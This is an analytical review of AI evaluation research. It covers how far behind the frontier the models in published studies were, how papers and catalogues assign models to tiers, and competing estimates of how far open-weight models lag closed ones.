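Gringras and Salahshoor averaged the ECI differences within four pairs of models to decide when a model is a full generation behind. The two models in each pair came from the same family and tier.

| Older model | Newer model | Difference in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.92 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.72 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Claude Opus 4 | 16.30 |
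| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.22 |

The mean difference is (9.92 + 11.72 + 16.30 + 11.22) / 4 = 12.29, which they rounded to 12. These differences come from an April 2026 copy of the index. Epoch AI's September scores give a mean of 12.2, using a slightly later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro than the one in the table, so refitting the index has not changed the rounded cut-off.

The result comes from only four pairs, three of them from Anthropic and none from OpenAI, whose models researchers test most. It also depends a good deal on the step from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4. Without that step, the mean would be 10.95, and the median paper's model would be almost exactly one generation behind.

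When the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a model that leads at release falls 12 points behind in about 10.3 months. GPT-5 took about that long. It came out on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150, and the first model to score at least 12 points higher was Claude Fable 5, released ten months later on 9 June 2026. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, and at that rate the same fall would have taken two years. A generation in this sense is a fixed distance in capability, so it covers less time when progress is faster.

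### What the papers tested and what they concluded

The median gap was 10.45 points, or about nine months at the current pace. The middle half of papers had gaps between 1.1 and 16.7 points, and 17% of all papers tested the frontier model itself. The median was lowest in scientific reasoning, at 3.09, and highest in education, at 12.63.

The median gap was 12.63 points for journal papers and 2.91 for preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review. Some of this difference may be artificial, because the 180-day rule also applies to preprints, many of which probably appear much sooner after the test. If so, the rule compares their models with a frontier that was already out of date when they were tested, which makes the gap look smaller.

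The gap widened by 4.07 points a year (95% interval 3.75 to 4.45). Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that the frontier improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the models in the papers improved about two-thirds as fast. The audit's abstract gives higher figures, 10.85 points for the gap and 5.53 points a year for its growth. These are probably left over from the audit's first version.

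The median gap fell from 12.63 points for papers published in 2023 to 2.21 for those from 2024, then rose to 14.01 for those from 2025 and 2026. The dip probably reflects how long GPT-4 led. In 2023, most papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was 12.63 points below GPT-4. By 2024, GPT-4 was the most common choice, and most of the tests in that year's papers would have been run while it was still the leader or close to it. Leads have been much shorter since then, so a researcher who picks the leading model today is much less likely to have a current one when the paper appears.

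An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the models tested, and the odds of this rose by 23% a year. Gringras and Salahshoor describe a typical case in which researchers test GPT-4o mini on written medical cases, without reasoning or tools, and report that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads only the abstract would reasonably conclude that current models can't diagnose patients.

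The 52.5% includes both weak and sound generalisations, although testing ten leading models supports a claim about language models better than testing a single small one. The estimate also depends on who judges the abstracts. Two people labelled a sample to correct for the software's mistakes, and the estimate is 50.2% using only one person's labels and 58.6% using only the other's.

Only 18.4% of the full texts stated when the test took place. Among those that tested a model capable of reasoning, 21.2% stated whether reasoning was on. Just 36 of 3,052 papers reported every setting that applied to their model.

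Gringras and Salahshoor also counted papers with three faults at once: a model at least 12 points behind, weak or unreported settings, and a general conclusion without a comparison to human performance. They found all three in 8.9% of the papers where a human comparison would be expected. This figure depends heavily on how the faults are defined. If either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison is enough for the third fault, it rises to 36.8%. If the second fault instead requires a paper to fail on basic settings, reasoning and tools together, only one of 9,434 papers has all three faults.

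### How much the headline depends on guesswork

Among the 746 papers that stated a test date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months of progress. This is a third of the headline figure, which corresponds to about nine months.

One explanation is that researchers run their tests earlier than the 180-day rule assumes. The median for all papers falls to 3.83 points, close to the figure for the dated papers, if the assumed delay is a year, and rises to 14.84 if it is zero.

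The dated papers may also be unusual. They are disproportionately medical, since 28% of medical papers with a full text gave a date, compared with 5% of coding papers. Researchers who record the date may take more care in choosing a model. Papers with a full text come more often from 2023 and 2024, so the 746 dated papers may include many from the year when the median gap was smallest. Applying the 180-day rule to these same papers would help show whether the rule or the selection of papers explains the difference. A median near 10 would mean the rule explains it, and a median near 3.5 would mean the selection does.

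Either way, the median paper tested a model behind the frontier, but the gap ranges from 0.3 to 1.2 generations depending on the assumed date, so "about one generation" is not a safe estimate. If a trailing frontier model is one within ten points of the leader, the median paper's model would just miss the tier on the headline figure and easily qualify on the figure from the dated papers. The spread among the dated papers is more informative than their median. At least a quarter of them tested the frontier model, and at least another quarter tested a model more than a generation behind.

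Missing version names create a similar problem. In 1,897 of the papers behind the headline figure, the main model is identified only as "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many different models. Gringras and Salahshoor treat it as GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 2023. If they had assumed that researchers used the best OpenAI model available in ChatGPT at the time, the overall median would have been 2.21 points.

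When a paper mentioned "ChatGPT" without a version, the auditors had to assume which model it meant. They checked this assumption against 189 of these papers whose full text names a particular OpenAI model. The assumption made the gap too large in 119 cases and was correct in the other 70. Using the named models left the overall median at 10.45, but this is little reassurance because the 189 papers are only 1.5% of the total. The opposite assumption would make the gap too small, since many researchers used older or free versions. Excluding every paper that mentions "ChatGPT" without a version avoids the guess and gives a median of 7.49, but it discards many papers.

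### Why the sibling gap is always positive

Gringras and Salahshoor found 4,014 papers that tested a model with a stronger sibling available, almost a third of the papers with a calculable gap. The median difference between the two models was 12.63 points. The difference had to be positive, because a paper enters this group only if the sibling has a higher score. The median therefore measures how large the difference is when a stronger sibling exists, but it isn't evidence that researchers tend to choose weaker models. The share of papers in the group is more useful for judging that.

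The size of the sibling gap also depends on a single release date and on the index used. In 2,588 of the 4,014 papers, the pair is GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which many people would call two generations rather than siblings. The audit's dates put these models 90 days apart, just inside the limit, but OpenAI gives GPT-4's release date as 14 March 2023, which puts them 91 days apart, outside the limit. Correcting the date lowers the median gap from 12.63 to 8.54 points. On the Artificial Analysis index, the median sibling gap is zero.

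### An outdated model does not make a finding wrong

The audit measures how far the tested models were behind the frontier, and Gringras and Salahshoor make clear that it does not measure whether the papers' findings are correct. They did not rerun any of the experiments with better models. A paper on how GPT-4o mini diagnosed a set of cases may be entirely correct about GPT-4o mini, and a hospital that plans to use a cheap model needs that information.

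Findings about what models can't do are the most likely to go out of date. Newer models will usually pass a test that an old model passed, but an old model's failure is weak evidence that a current one would fail. Gringras and Salahshoor checked whether papers with negative conclusions had tested weaker models, and found no evidence that they had. Those papers had gaps 0.29 points smaller than papers with positive conclusions, and the 95% interval, from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger, includes zero.

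The audit can't determine why researchers test older models, but two factors probably contribute. Peer review takes months, and evaluating a frontier reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as evaluating a smaller or non-reasoning model from the same family.

### A separate count of medical papers

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) also found a widening gap, which they measured in time instead of capability. They collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026 from PubMed, an index of biomedical research. For 5,775 of these, they could calculate the time from the release of the newest model named in the title or abstract to the paper's publication. The mean rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) in early 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the second quarter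 of 2026.

Some increase was inevitable because a model family with no new releases gets one quarter older every quarter. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept using the same mix of families as in 2023. Researchers moved to newer models, but this offset only 56% of the ageing.

The two studies are hard to compare directly. The lag in the medical study runs until publication, so it includes peer review, while the audit is meant to measure the gap on the day of the test. Release dates also can't distinguish a flagship from a weaker model in the same family released on the same day. Gringras and Salahshoor write that neither study replicates the other, though it is somewhat reassuring that two different methods both found a growing gap.

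Randomised trials, the most rigorous medical studies, used the oldest models. The model named in the median randomised trial was released 21 months before publication, compared with 3 months for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model, not the slowness of trials, because 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, and trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies.

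That evidence is weaker than it looks. A trial that chose GPT-3.5 when it was new and took two years to finish would count as choosing a discontinued family, even though the delay was the real cause. For families still in development, Bin Tareaf and colleagues assume that a paper used the latest version available at publication. A slow trial of an early GPT-4 therefore gets the same date as a quick study of a later one, which hides the delay they were looking for. This group also had only 22 trials.

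### A checklist for reporting the model

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. The first items cover the model's exact version, the provider and means of access, and the date of the test. The next ones cover the model's tier within its family and the reason for choosing that tier, the kind of claim the paper makes, and any comparison with people or other systems. Five items cover reasoning mode, reasoning effort, tools, supporting software and prompts. The twelfth covers sampling settings and the number of runs, and the thirteenth covers whether the conclusions match the evidence.

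Three of the items would be compulsory: the exact model version, the kind of claim, and whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option. A journal would reject a paper without review if it failed any of them. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that reporting all three would take about two sentences. For the kind of claim, authors would state whether their results concern the frontier, a model in practical use or a particular tier, and the model they tested would have to fit that claim. For example, a paper that tested GPT-5.4-mini could make a claim about practical use, but would fail if it presented the results as describing the frontier.

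The three compulsory items don't include the test date, which is odd given how much trouble missing dates caused the audit. A reader who knows the exact version but not the date can't tell whether the model was at the frontier when the researchers used it. The checklist's separate specification and journal template require the date and the version, but not the other two items. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge that they have not yet reconciled the two rules. Adding the date to the compulsory three would take only a few more words, and their follow-up audit, planned for 2028, could then rely much less on the 180-day guess.

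## Tiers assigned by hand in research papers and model catalogues

Many papers compare groups of models, and researchers usually assign models to these groups by hand. Two papers from 2026 place Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released that January, in different tiers. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* puts it in a comparison tier below the frontier, while *DSEffi-Bench* puts it in a tier called "Open Frontier". Neither paper's rule for assigning tiers refers to how capable the model is.

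### Twenty-one frontier models from four companies

The imagination study tests whether models that produce more novel ideas also make more unsupported claims. Each of its 79 models answered the same 80 prompts, such as one to solve a practical problem with a short list of tools. Software scored every answer for novelty that the prompt allowed and for claims that the prompt did not support. The researchers split the models into 21 frontier and 58 comparison models by "release recency and product position", using only descriptive information about the models, not their scores.

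The tier criteria include no cut-off date and don't define product position. In practice, the tiers follow brand names. All 21 frontier models are closed and come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. The frontier tier includes the whole GPT-4.1 family, even the tiny GPT-4.1 nano, but leaves out o3, a much stronger model that OpenAI released two days after GPT-4.1. It also includes GPT-5 nano but not Claude Haiku 4.5, which is newer and, like GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in its range. The table adds Epoch AI's ECI scores from June 2026.

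| Model | Tier in the study | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | Frontier | April 2025 | 130.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | Frontier | April 2025 | 137.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | Frontier | August 2025 | 140.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Comparison | October 2025 | 142.9 |
| GLM-5 | Comparison | February 2026 | 146.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Comparison | December 2025 | 146.6 |
| o3 | Comparison | April 2025 | 147.1 |
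| Kimi K2.6 | Comparison | April 2026 | 151.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Frontier | April 2026 | 156.3 |

Release date doesn't explain the split, since 12 of the 21 frontier models date from 2025 and 21 of the 58 comparison models date from 2026. Sorting by date alone would be no better, because a tier of every 2026 release would have 30 models, including Qwen3.5-4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop.

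Sorting by ECI changes the frontier tier even more. GPT-5.5 Pro led in June with 161.3, so a rule that models must be within ten points of the leader would require a score of at least 151.3. At least ten of the 21 frontier models would drop out, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kimi K2.6 would narrowly qualify.

The ECI is an imperfect measure here because it reflects each model's best results at any setting, whereas the researchers switched reasoning off. Doing so puts a model like Kimi K2.6 at a disadvantage but doesn't affect GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode. Still, the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of Qwen3-235B are only about six points apart. If Kimi K2.6 lost that much, it would remain about eight points above GPT-4.1.

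The researchers found no difference between their tiers in imagination or hallucination, and got the same result under seven unlisted rules that ignored scores. This is weak evidence that capability makes no difference. The frontier tier runs from 131 to 156 points, about two generations by Gringras and Salahshoor's measure, and it overlaps heavily with the comparison tier, which would dilute any real effect.

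The test also distinguishes poorly between models. Among the 58 models with a complete set of answers, differences between prompts account for 74.5% of the variation in imagination scores, and differences between models account for 0.41%. Only 54 of the 1,653 pairs of models had clearly different scores. Sorting the models into better tiers might reveal a difference in hallucination, which the test measures more reliably, but probably not in imagination.

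The paper's main finding doesn't use the tiers, so moving GPT-4.1 to another tier wouldn't change it. Across the 79 models, 23 correlations between a kind of imagination and a kind of hallucination passed the statistical checks, and 22 of them were negative. For instance, models that drew better analogies were less likely to carry facts from one subject into another where they didn't belong.

### Re-sorting sixteen models that write code

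The tiers matter more in *DSEffi-Bench*, which consists of 1,000 data-science tasks adapted from the programming site Stack Overflow. It tests whether a model's code works and gives an efficiency score for how fast the code runs on the tasks the model solved. On each task, the fastest correct solution from any model or the human experts gets 100%, the slowest gets zero, and the rest fall in between on a logarithmic scale.

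The researchers sorted 16 models into three tiers by "accessibility and specialization". Closed Frontier has four closed general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4-mini. Open Frontier has five open-weight general-purpose models, and Open Coder has seven open-weight models built for programming. No tier requires a minimum capability or a particular release date, so "frontier" here means little more than "general-purpose".

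Open Coder models averaged 50.2% on efficiency and Open Frontier models 64.3%. The researchers conclude that special training on code does not close the gap. But the Open Frontier models are also generally newer. All five came out between December 2025 and April 2026, while five of the seven coders date from 2024 or earlier. The other two are Devstral 2, from December 2025, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, from February 2026.

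The table shows how the differences between tier averages, in percentage points, change when some models move to another tier or are left out.

| Comparison | Correctness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Open Frontier minus all seven coders | 19.1 | 14.1 |
| Open Frontier minus the two recent coders | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| Closed Frontier minus Open Frontier | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| The same, with GPT-5.4-mini in the lower tier | 9.9 | 3.5 |

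Comparing only recent models removes most of the correctness gap between generalists and coders. The efficiency gap shrinks by about 40%, so the results still support a weaker version of the researchers' conclusion. This comparison includes only two coders, and model size might explain some of the remaining efficiency gap.

GPT-5.4-mini has an ECI of 149.0, seven points below GPT-5.4 and within a point of Kimi K2.5. Sorting the general-purpose models by ECI would therefore probably group it with the open-weight models. Moving it there removes about a third of the efficiency gap between the upper and lower tiers. Each placement has a large effect because one tier has only four models and the other five.

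The researchers also report that each tier has its own weaknesses. They classified the reason for the speed difference in 868 pairs of correct solutions, where each pair had one slow and one fast solution to the same task. One common reason was a loop that handled values one at a time when a single operation could have processed them all. This explained 7.3% of the cases in which a Closed Frontier model wrote the slow solution, and 29.6% of those in which an Open Coder model did. Age could be the cause here too, and a breakdown by tier can't show whether the two recent coders also tend to write such loops.

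### DeepSeek on both sides of the line

Researchers can misjudge whether a model is open, though this should be easier to judge than its capability. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 pairs of opposite traits, such as kind and cruel, and compared the answers with people's ratings of 2,000 fictional characters. They report that closed models describe coherent characters (for example, GPT-5 resembles Data, the android from *Star Trek*), while open models describe weak or contradictory ones.

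DeepSeek-V3 is classified as open source in the abstract and the opening list of models, but as one of the "closed-source frontier models" in the results. The abstract is right about access, since DeepSeek publishes the weights. The heading of the opening list gives 12 closed models, but the list has only 11.

Moving DeepSeek-V3 to the open group changes one of the study's clearest results. Prama and colleagues measured how well each model's ratings fit together by predicting each rating from the other 463, using patterns in people's ratings of the characters. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.760 to 0.870 for the models they counted as closed and below 0.5 for those they counted as open. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.772 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a closed model, scored 0.760, so the move makes the two groups overlap. The broad contrast remains, because the difference between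 the group averages falls only from 0.67 to 0.62.

Moving DeepSeek-V3 to the open group does more damage to the explanation of the contrast. Prama and colleagues attribute the contrast to the training that shapes a model's behaviour, and argue that size alone can't explain it because Llama 4, "the largest open source model evaluated", gave some of the weakest results. But DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, and the larger of the two Llama 4 models in Epoch AI's data has 400 billion. If DeepSeek-V3 is open, the largest open model is also by far the most consistent one. The remaining open models have between 7 and 70 billion weights. Size may therefore explain more of the contrast than Prama and colleagues allow, although Llama 4 remains an exception.

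The temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters into a model's answers, is also unclear. One passage gives a temperature of 1 for all the ratings, while another gives zero for the closed models. At zero, a model gives its most likely answer nearly every time. If the second passage is correct and the open models ran at 1, some of the noise in the open models' self-descriptions came from the setting.

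### Circular reasoning and brand names

Sorting models by metadata avoids circular reasoning. If a researcher called the highest scorers on an imagination test "frontier" and then concluded that frontier models are more imaginative, the conclusion would follow from the labels. Sorting by metadata also lets researchers fix the groups before they run the test, so they can't adjust the boundary afterwards to get a more interesting result.

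Metadata includes the developer's marketing, because a company chooses its model names and decides whether to present a release as a flagship or a budget product. A researcher who relies on these signals will tend to overrate small models from famous families and underrate strong ones from less famous companies. The imagination study did both. Its tiers are reasonable for comparing American flagship brands with everything else, but "frontier" is a misleading name for them.

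Assigning tiers by an outside measure of capability, such as the ECI, is a compromise. It uses scores from other tests, so a difference between tiers on the new test is not true by definition. The comparison is still partly circular if the new test closely resembles the ones behind the index.

A statistical control can also introduce circularity. To check whether general capability explained its results, *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* controlled for each model's rating from public voting or, where there was none, the model's average score on the other kinds of imagination. The overall correlation between imagination and hallucination then shrank from −0.41 to −0.09. The paper acknowledges that this stand-in for capability is itself a measure of imagination, which makes the smaller figure hard to interpret.

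Researchers can often do without tiers by plotting each model's result against its ECI score, which would show whether the result changes with capability. When they want tiers, they could choose the outside measure and the cut-off in advance and then repeat the analysis with a second rule, as in the re-sorting of the coding models. A difference that appears under only one rule probably reflects the sorting more than the models.

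### Catalogues and rankings of developers

Circularity is a minor concern for catalogue editors, because they are helping people choose a model rather than testing a claim about tiers. Kalra introduced the European Open Source AI Index's three performance classes in April 2025 because benchmarks and leaderboards change constantly and raw scores don't always reflect how useful a model is. The top class, Latest, is "a small, curated set of top-performing models" that the editors choose after consulting a range of popular benchmarks.

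Unlike the rule in the imagination study, the rule for the Latest class considers performance. But outsiders can't reproduce the selection, because Kalra doesn't name the benchmarks or say how the editors weigh them. The editors revise the class "periodically" as stronger models emerge, with no fixed schedule. A model's inclusion in Latest therefore shows that the editors thought well of it at some point, but not how far behind it may have fallen since.

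The catalogue as a whole also lags behind new releases. The version of 3 July 2026 lists DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5. By then DeepSeek had released V4, Moonshot had released Kimi K2.6 and K2.7 Code, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, which scores six ECI points more than GLM-5. The lag is a minor flaw, because Kalra describes the classes as an addition to the openness grades, but it makes "Latest" a poor substitute for "open-source frontier" at a stated date.

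In 2025, Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand ranked Chinese developers of open models rather than the models themselves. Their ranking helps readers decide whose next release to watch, but a company's rank is a poor guide to any particular model. The four DeepSeek models in *DSEffi-Bench* solved between 17.1% and 57.7% of the tasks. Giving all four DeepSeek's rank would put a small coding model from 2024 in the same tier as a general-purpose model from April 2026.

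### What makes a tier checkable

A tier is checkable if someone else can apply the rule to the same models and get the same groups. "Release recency and product position" fails this test because it gives no reason to separate o3 from GPT-4.1. "Within ten ECI points of the best public model" passes if the researchers also state the date. According to Epoch AI's June figures, Kimi K2.5, Qwen 3.6 Plus and GPT-5.4 mini all met that rule on 22 April 2026, but none did a day later because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro.

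Readers also need the exact version of each model to look up its release date and scores. *DSEffi-Bench* gives every model's official identifier. Prama and colleagues list "GPT-4.0", which could mean GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and "Llama-4", which could be either of two models. Using Gringras and Salahshoor's checklist would reveal these omissions.

A model's apparent strengths can depend on the settings used to run it. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* compares models' scores on hard science questions with the scores predicted from their coding results. When GPT-5.4 ran at the highest computing effort instead of the standard level, its science score rose by 7.8 percentage points relative to that prediction. A paper that sorts models by ECI but tests them at low effort should therefore state the effort level.

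Researchers need to report both whether a model's weights are public and how they accessed the model. Anyone can download DeepSeek-V3, but many people use it through an online service, as they would a closed model. Prama and colleagues may have confused the two facts when they classified DeepSeek-V3 as "closed-source", since they write that they ran all twelve models in that group through online services.

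## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in 2026 range from about two to ten months. Analysts mostly compared the same few leading models, but they used different tests, different rules for deciding when one model had matched another, and different ways of averaging results.

### What a lag measures

Raschka uses a simple rule:

lag at release = day the weights became public − first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score

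By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B lagged closed models by 71 days. Meta published its weights on 23 July 2024, 71 days after OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May, so GPT-4o was presumably the first closed model to reach Llama's score. DeepSeek-R1 lagged by 130 days. It was released on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview and o1-mini came out on 12 September 2024.

The lag today runs to the current date instead of the release date. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for instance, was 64 days at release and 93 days on 3 December 2026. The lag at release shows how quickly open-weight developers catch up, while the lag today shows how dated the best downloadable model is.

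Until an open-weight model matches a closed model's score, only the minimum lag at that score is known. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November and scored 368 on the Progress Index. The best open-weight score on 3 December was 337, so the lag at 368 will be at least 24 days. An average of completed lags leaves out such cases and can make open-weight developers look faster than they are.

Some of these unfinished gaps last a long time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis from about August 2025, used WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had caught up with OpenAI's o1 models on these tasks. That gap was already longer than most lags analysts report, but an average of completed lags would have omitted it.

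The rule also measures the time between releases, which can differ from the time between technical achievements. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI waited 218 days to release GPT-4 after finishing its training. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming that Anthropic finished training the underlying Mythos model in mid-February. If closed developers hold models back longer than open-weight developers do, perhaps for safety testing, the lag between releases understates the technical lead.

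### The main estimates

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones on hacking tasks. The table compares this estimate with six others. One of them, from about May 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones.

| Source | Scale | Rule | Lag |
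|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index | Individual flagships, at release | About 2 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI | Average over scores, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI | Average over days, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | ECI for cybersecurity | Best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks | Two leading open-weight models, at release | 4 to 7 months |
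| Mozilla, September 2026 | Task lengths measured by METR | Fitted trends | 4.4 months |
| 17 benchmarks, about May 2026 | Nine public tests | First open-weight model past each score | 4 to 6 months |
| 17 benchmarks, about May 2026 | Eight private tests | First open-weight model past each score | 8 to 10 months |

The lag can be longer on narrower tests than on the general indices. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, from September 2026.

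### How the rule changes the answer

Even on a single index, the lag depends on what counts as a match. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last day on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It counted the two as matched if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of resampled versions of the benchmark data. The average lag would be six months if the open-weight model had to score higher outright.

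Kimi K2.6, for example, was released on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 on the index at the time. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5, which Google had released 153 days earlier. If a difference of less than two points is too small to be significant, the two models were level, and the lag runs from the release of the first clearly better closed model. That was GPT-5.2 Pro at the earliest, released on 11 December 2025, so the lag was at most 130 days.

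The six-month figure is easier to compare with Raschka's because both rules use the scores as they stand. It also fits better with the average gap of eight index points (90% interval 7 to 11) that Epoch AI found. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, a gain of eight points takes almost seven months.

Averaging over days also gives a longer lag than averaging over releases. Suppose open-weight developers release a new best model every two months, and each is three months behind when it comes out. The lag grows from three months to five before the next release brings it back to three, so it averages four months across all days, compared with three at release.

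In October 2025, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models took to reach each score on the index after closed models had reached it, again treating statistical ties as matches. The average delay was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The May 2026 estimate of 4 months averages something different, so the increase is not good evidence that the gap has grown.

### Seventy-one days or more than a year

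Raschka's figure of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B seems to conflict with the WeirdML analysis, which found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 and that Llama 3.1 405B was the first to do so. The WeirdML count starts in June 2023, about 13 months before Llama's release, because earlier versions of GPT-4 could not take in enough text for the test.

The 71 days are the time between a closed model first reaching Llama's score and Llama's release, while the 13 months are how long GPT-4's score went unmatched, so both figures can be true even on a single index. By Epoch AI's count in October 2025, DeepSeek-V2 was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, about 14 months after GPT-4's release. About two months later, Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so its lag was zero.

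This was possible because closed models had improved slowly after GPT-4. In those scores, GPT-4 had 126, Llama 128.1 and GPT-4o 128.4, so Llama's closest match was GPT-4o, from May 2024, and the lag was about two months. If Llama had scored just over two points lower, GPT-4 would already have matched it in March 2023, and the lag would have been 16 months. When closed models improve this slowly, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in the scores can change the lag by more than a year.

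DeepSeek-R1's lag depends even more on the choice of test. On the Progress Index, R1 came 130 days after the model it matched, which was released the same day as o1-preview. On a different set of benchmarks used by Cloutier and colleagues, R1 scored 12.1 points below OpenAI's o1. An updated version closed that gap in May 2025, after eight and a half months. On WeirdML, even the updated version did not close the gap.

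### One model with five lags

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model of its time, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Three groups of testers matched it with four different closed models.

| Test | Closed model at the same level | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
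| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tests | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 of its short tasks, which test particular skills such as finding a vulnerability or breaking a cipher. The long simulations require a model to plan and carry out a whole attack. One has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI considers the seven-month figure weaker evidence because AISI has fewer simulations than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stops partway lacks the hacking skill for the next step or can't keep track of a long job.

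CAISI found that GLM-5.2 trails closed models by about four months on cyber and six months overall, whereas Barry found a longer lag on cyber than overall. Barry's figure is for GLM-5.3, a later model, and the two organisations use different tests.

The estimates differ more for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.2 months behind, the smallest gap on that chart. CAISI puts it about eight months behind the frontier. On AISI's short hacking tasks, it was about five months behind. In the long simulated attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new.

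Kimi K3's results also vary by task. Mozilla reports that it came first in a public vote on website code, ahead of every closed model. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Claude Fable 5, which means graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time. Most of the results in Mozilla's comparison come from developers' own tests.

### Public and private questions

The largest systematic difference in the estimates is between public and private tests. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. For each benchmark, public or private, the analysts set score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so.

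Public benchmark questions can leak into training data. Cloutier and colleagues explain that developers can also train for a public benchmark without using its questions, by building environments that closely mimic its tasks and using them for reinforcement learning. Closed developers can do all this too. The difference in lag suggests that open-weight developers do more of it, or that they depend more on benchmark scores because they have fewer paying customers to learn from.

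But the private figures may be too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and a faulty set-up there can lower a model's score without anyone noticing. Some of the private tests are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, for example, which could have helped a closed model pass a threshold early and so lengthened the measured lag. The private tests also cover different subjects from the public ones, including all the tests classed as reasoning, so part of the difference between the private and public figures could come from the subject.

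Other evidence is consistent with the private tests. For instance, the gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened in October when the company added private questions, although it also added new agent tasks.

Users' judgements of Kimi K3 fit this pattern. Raschka's rule puts it 95 days behind at release. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was at least four months behind and more likely six, and expected it to do better on benchmarks than in practice. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their own benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because they considered Anthropic's surrounding software better. These are only opinions from a few experienced users, but someone who plans to give a model unfamiliar work should probably expect a lag closer to the private figures than to the public ones.

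### The line that reached zero on 3 December

A chart circulating on Twitter in June 2026 showed the gap between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrinking steadily from the summer of 2024. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend with a straight line and found that the gap would reach zero on that date. Dborin, a founder of the company Doubleword, did not take the forecast seriously and went on to show how fragile it was.

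He repeated the calculation for all 18 measures that Artificial Analysis made available. The average lag was just under five months, and its trend line was almost flat for the whole period. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other measures it had grown moderately.

An average can hide such a large change because small changes in the other measures can offset it. If the lag on one measure falls by about 13.5 months, a rise of only 0.8 months in each of the other 17 keeps the average the same. An index that weights coding heavily will show open-weight models catching up, while a plain average over many subjects will not.

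In measurements Raschka published on 3 December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind and 31 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the Progress Index. Amazon's new Ergo was almost six months behind.

This is an imperfect test of the line, because Dborin extended a trend on the Intelligence Index and Raschka used the Progress Index. Artificial Analysis replaced the version of the Intelligence Index that Dborin used in October, so nobody could have continued the original trend unchanged. The best closed model was also clearly ahead on the new version.

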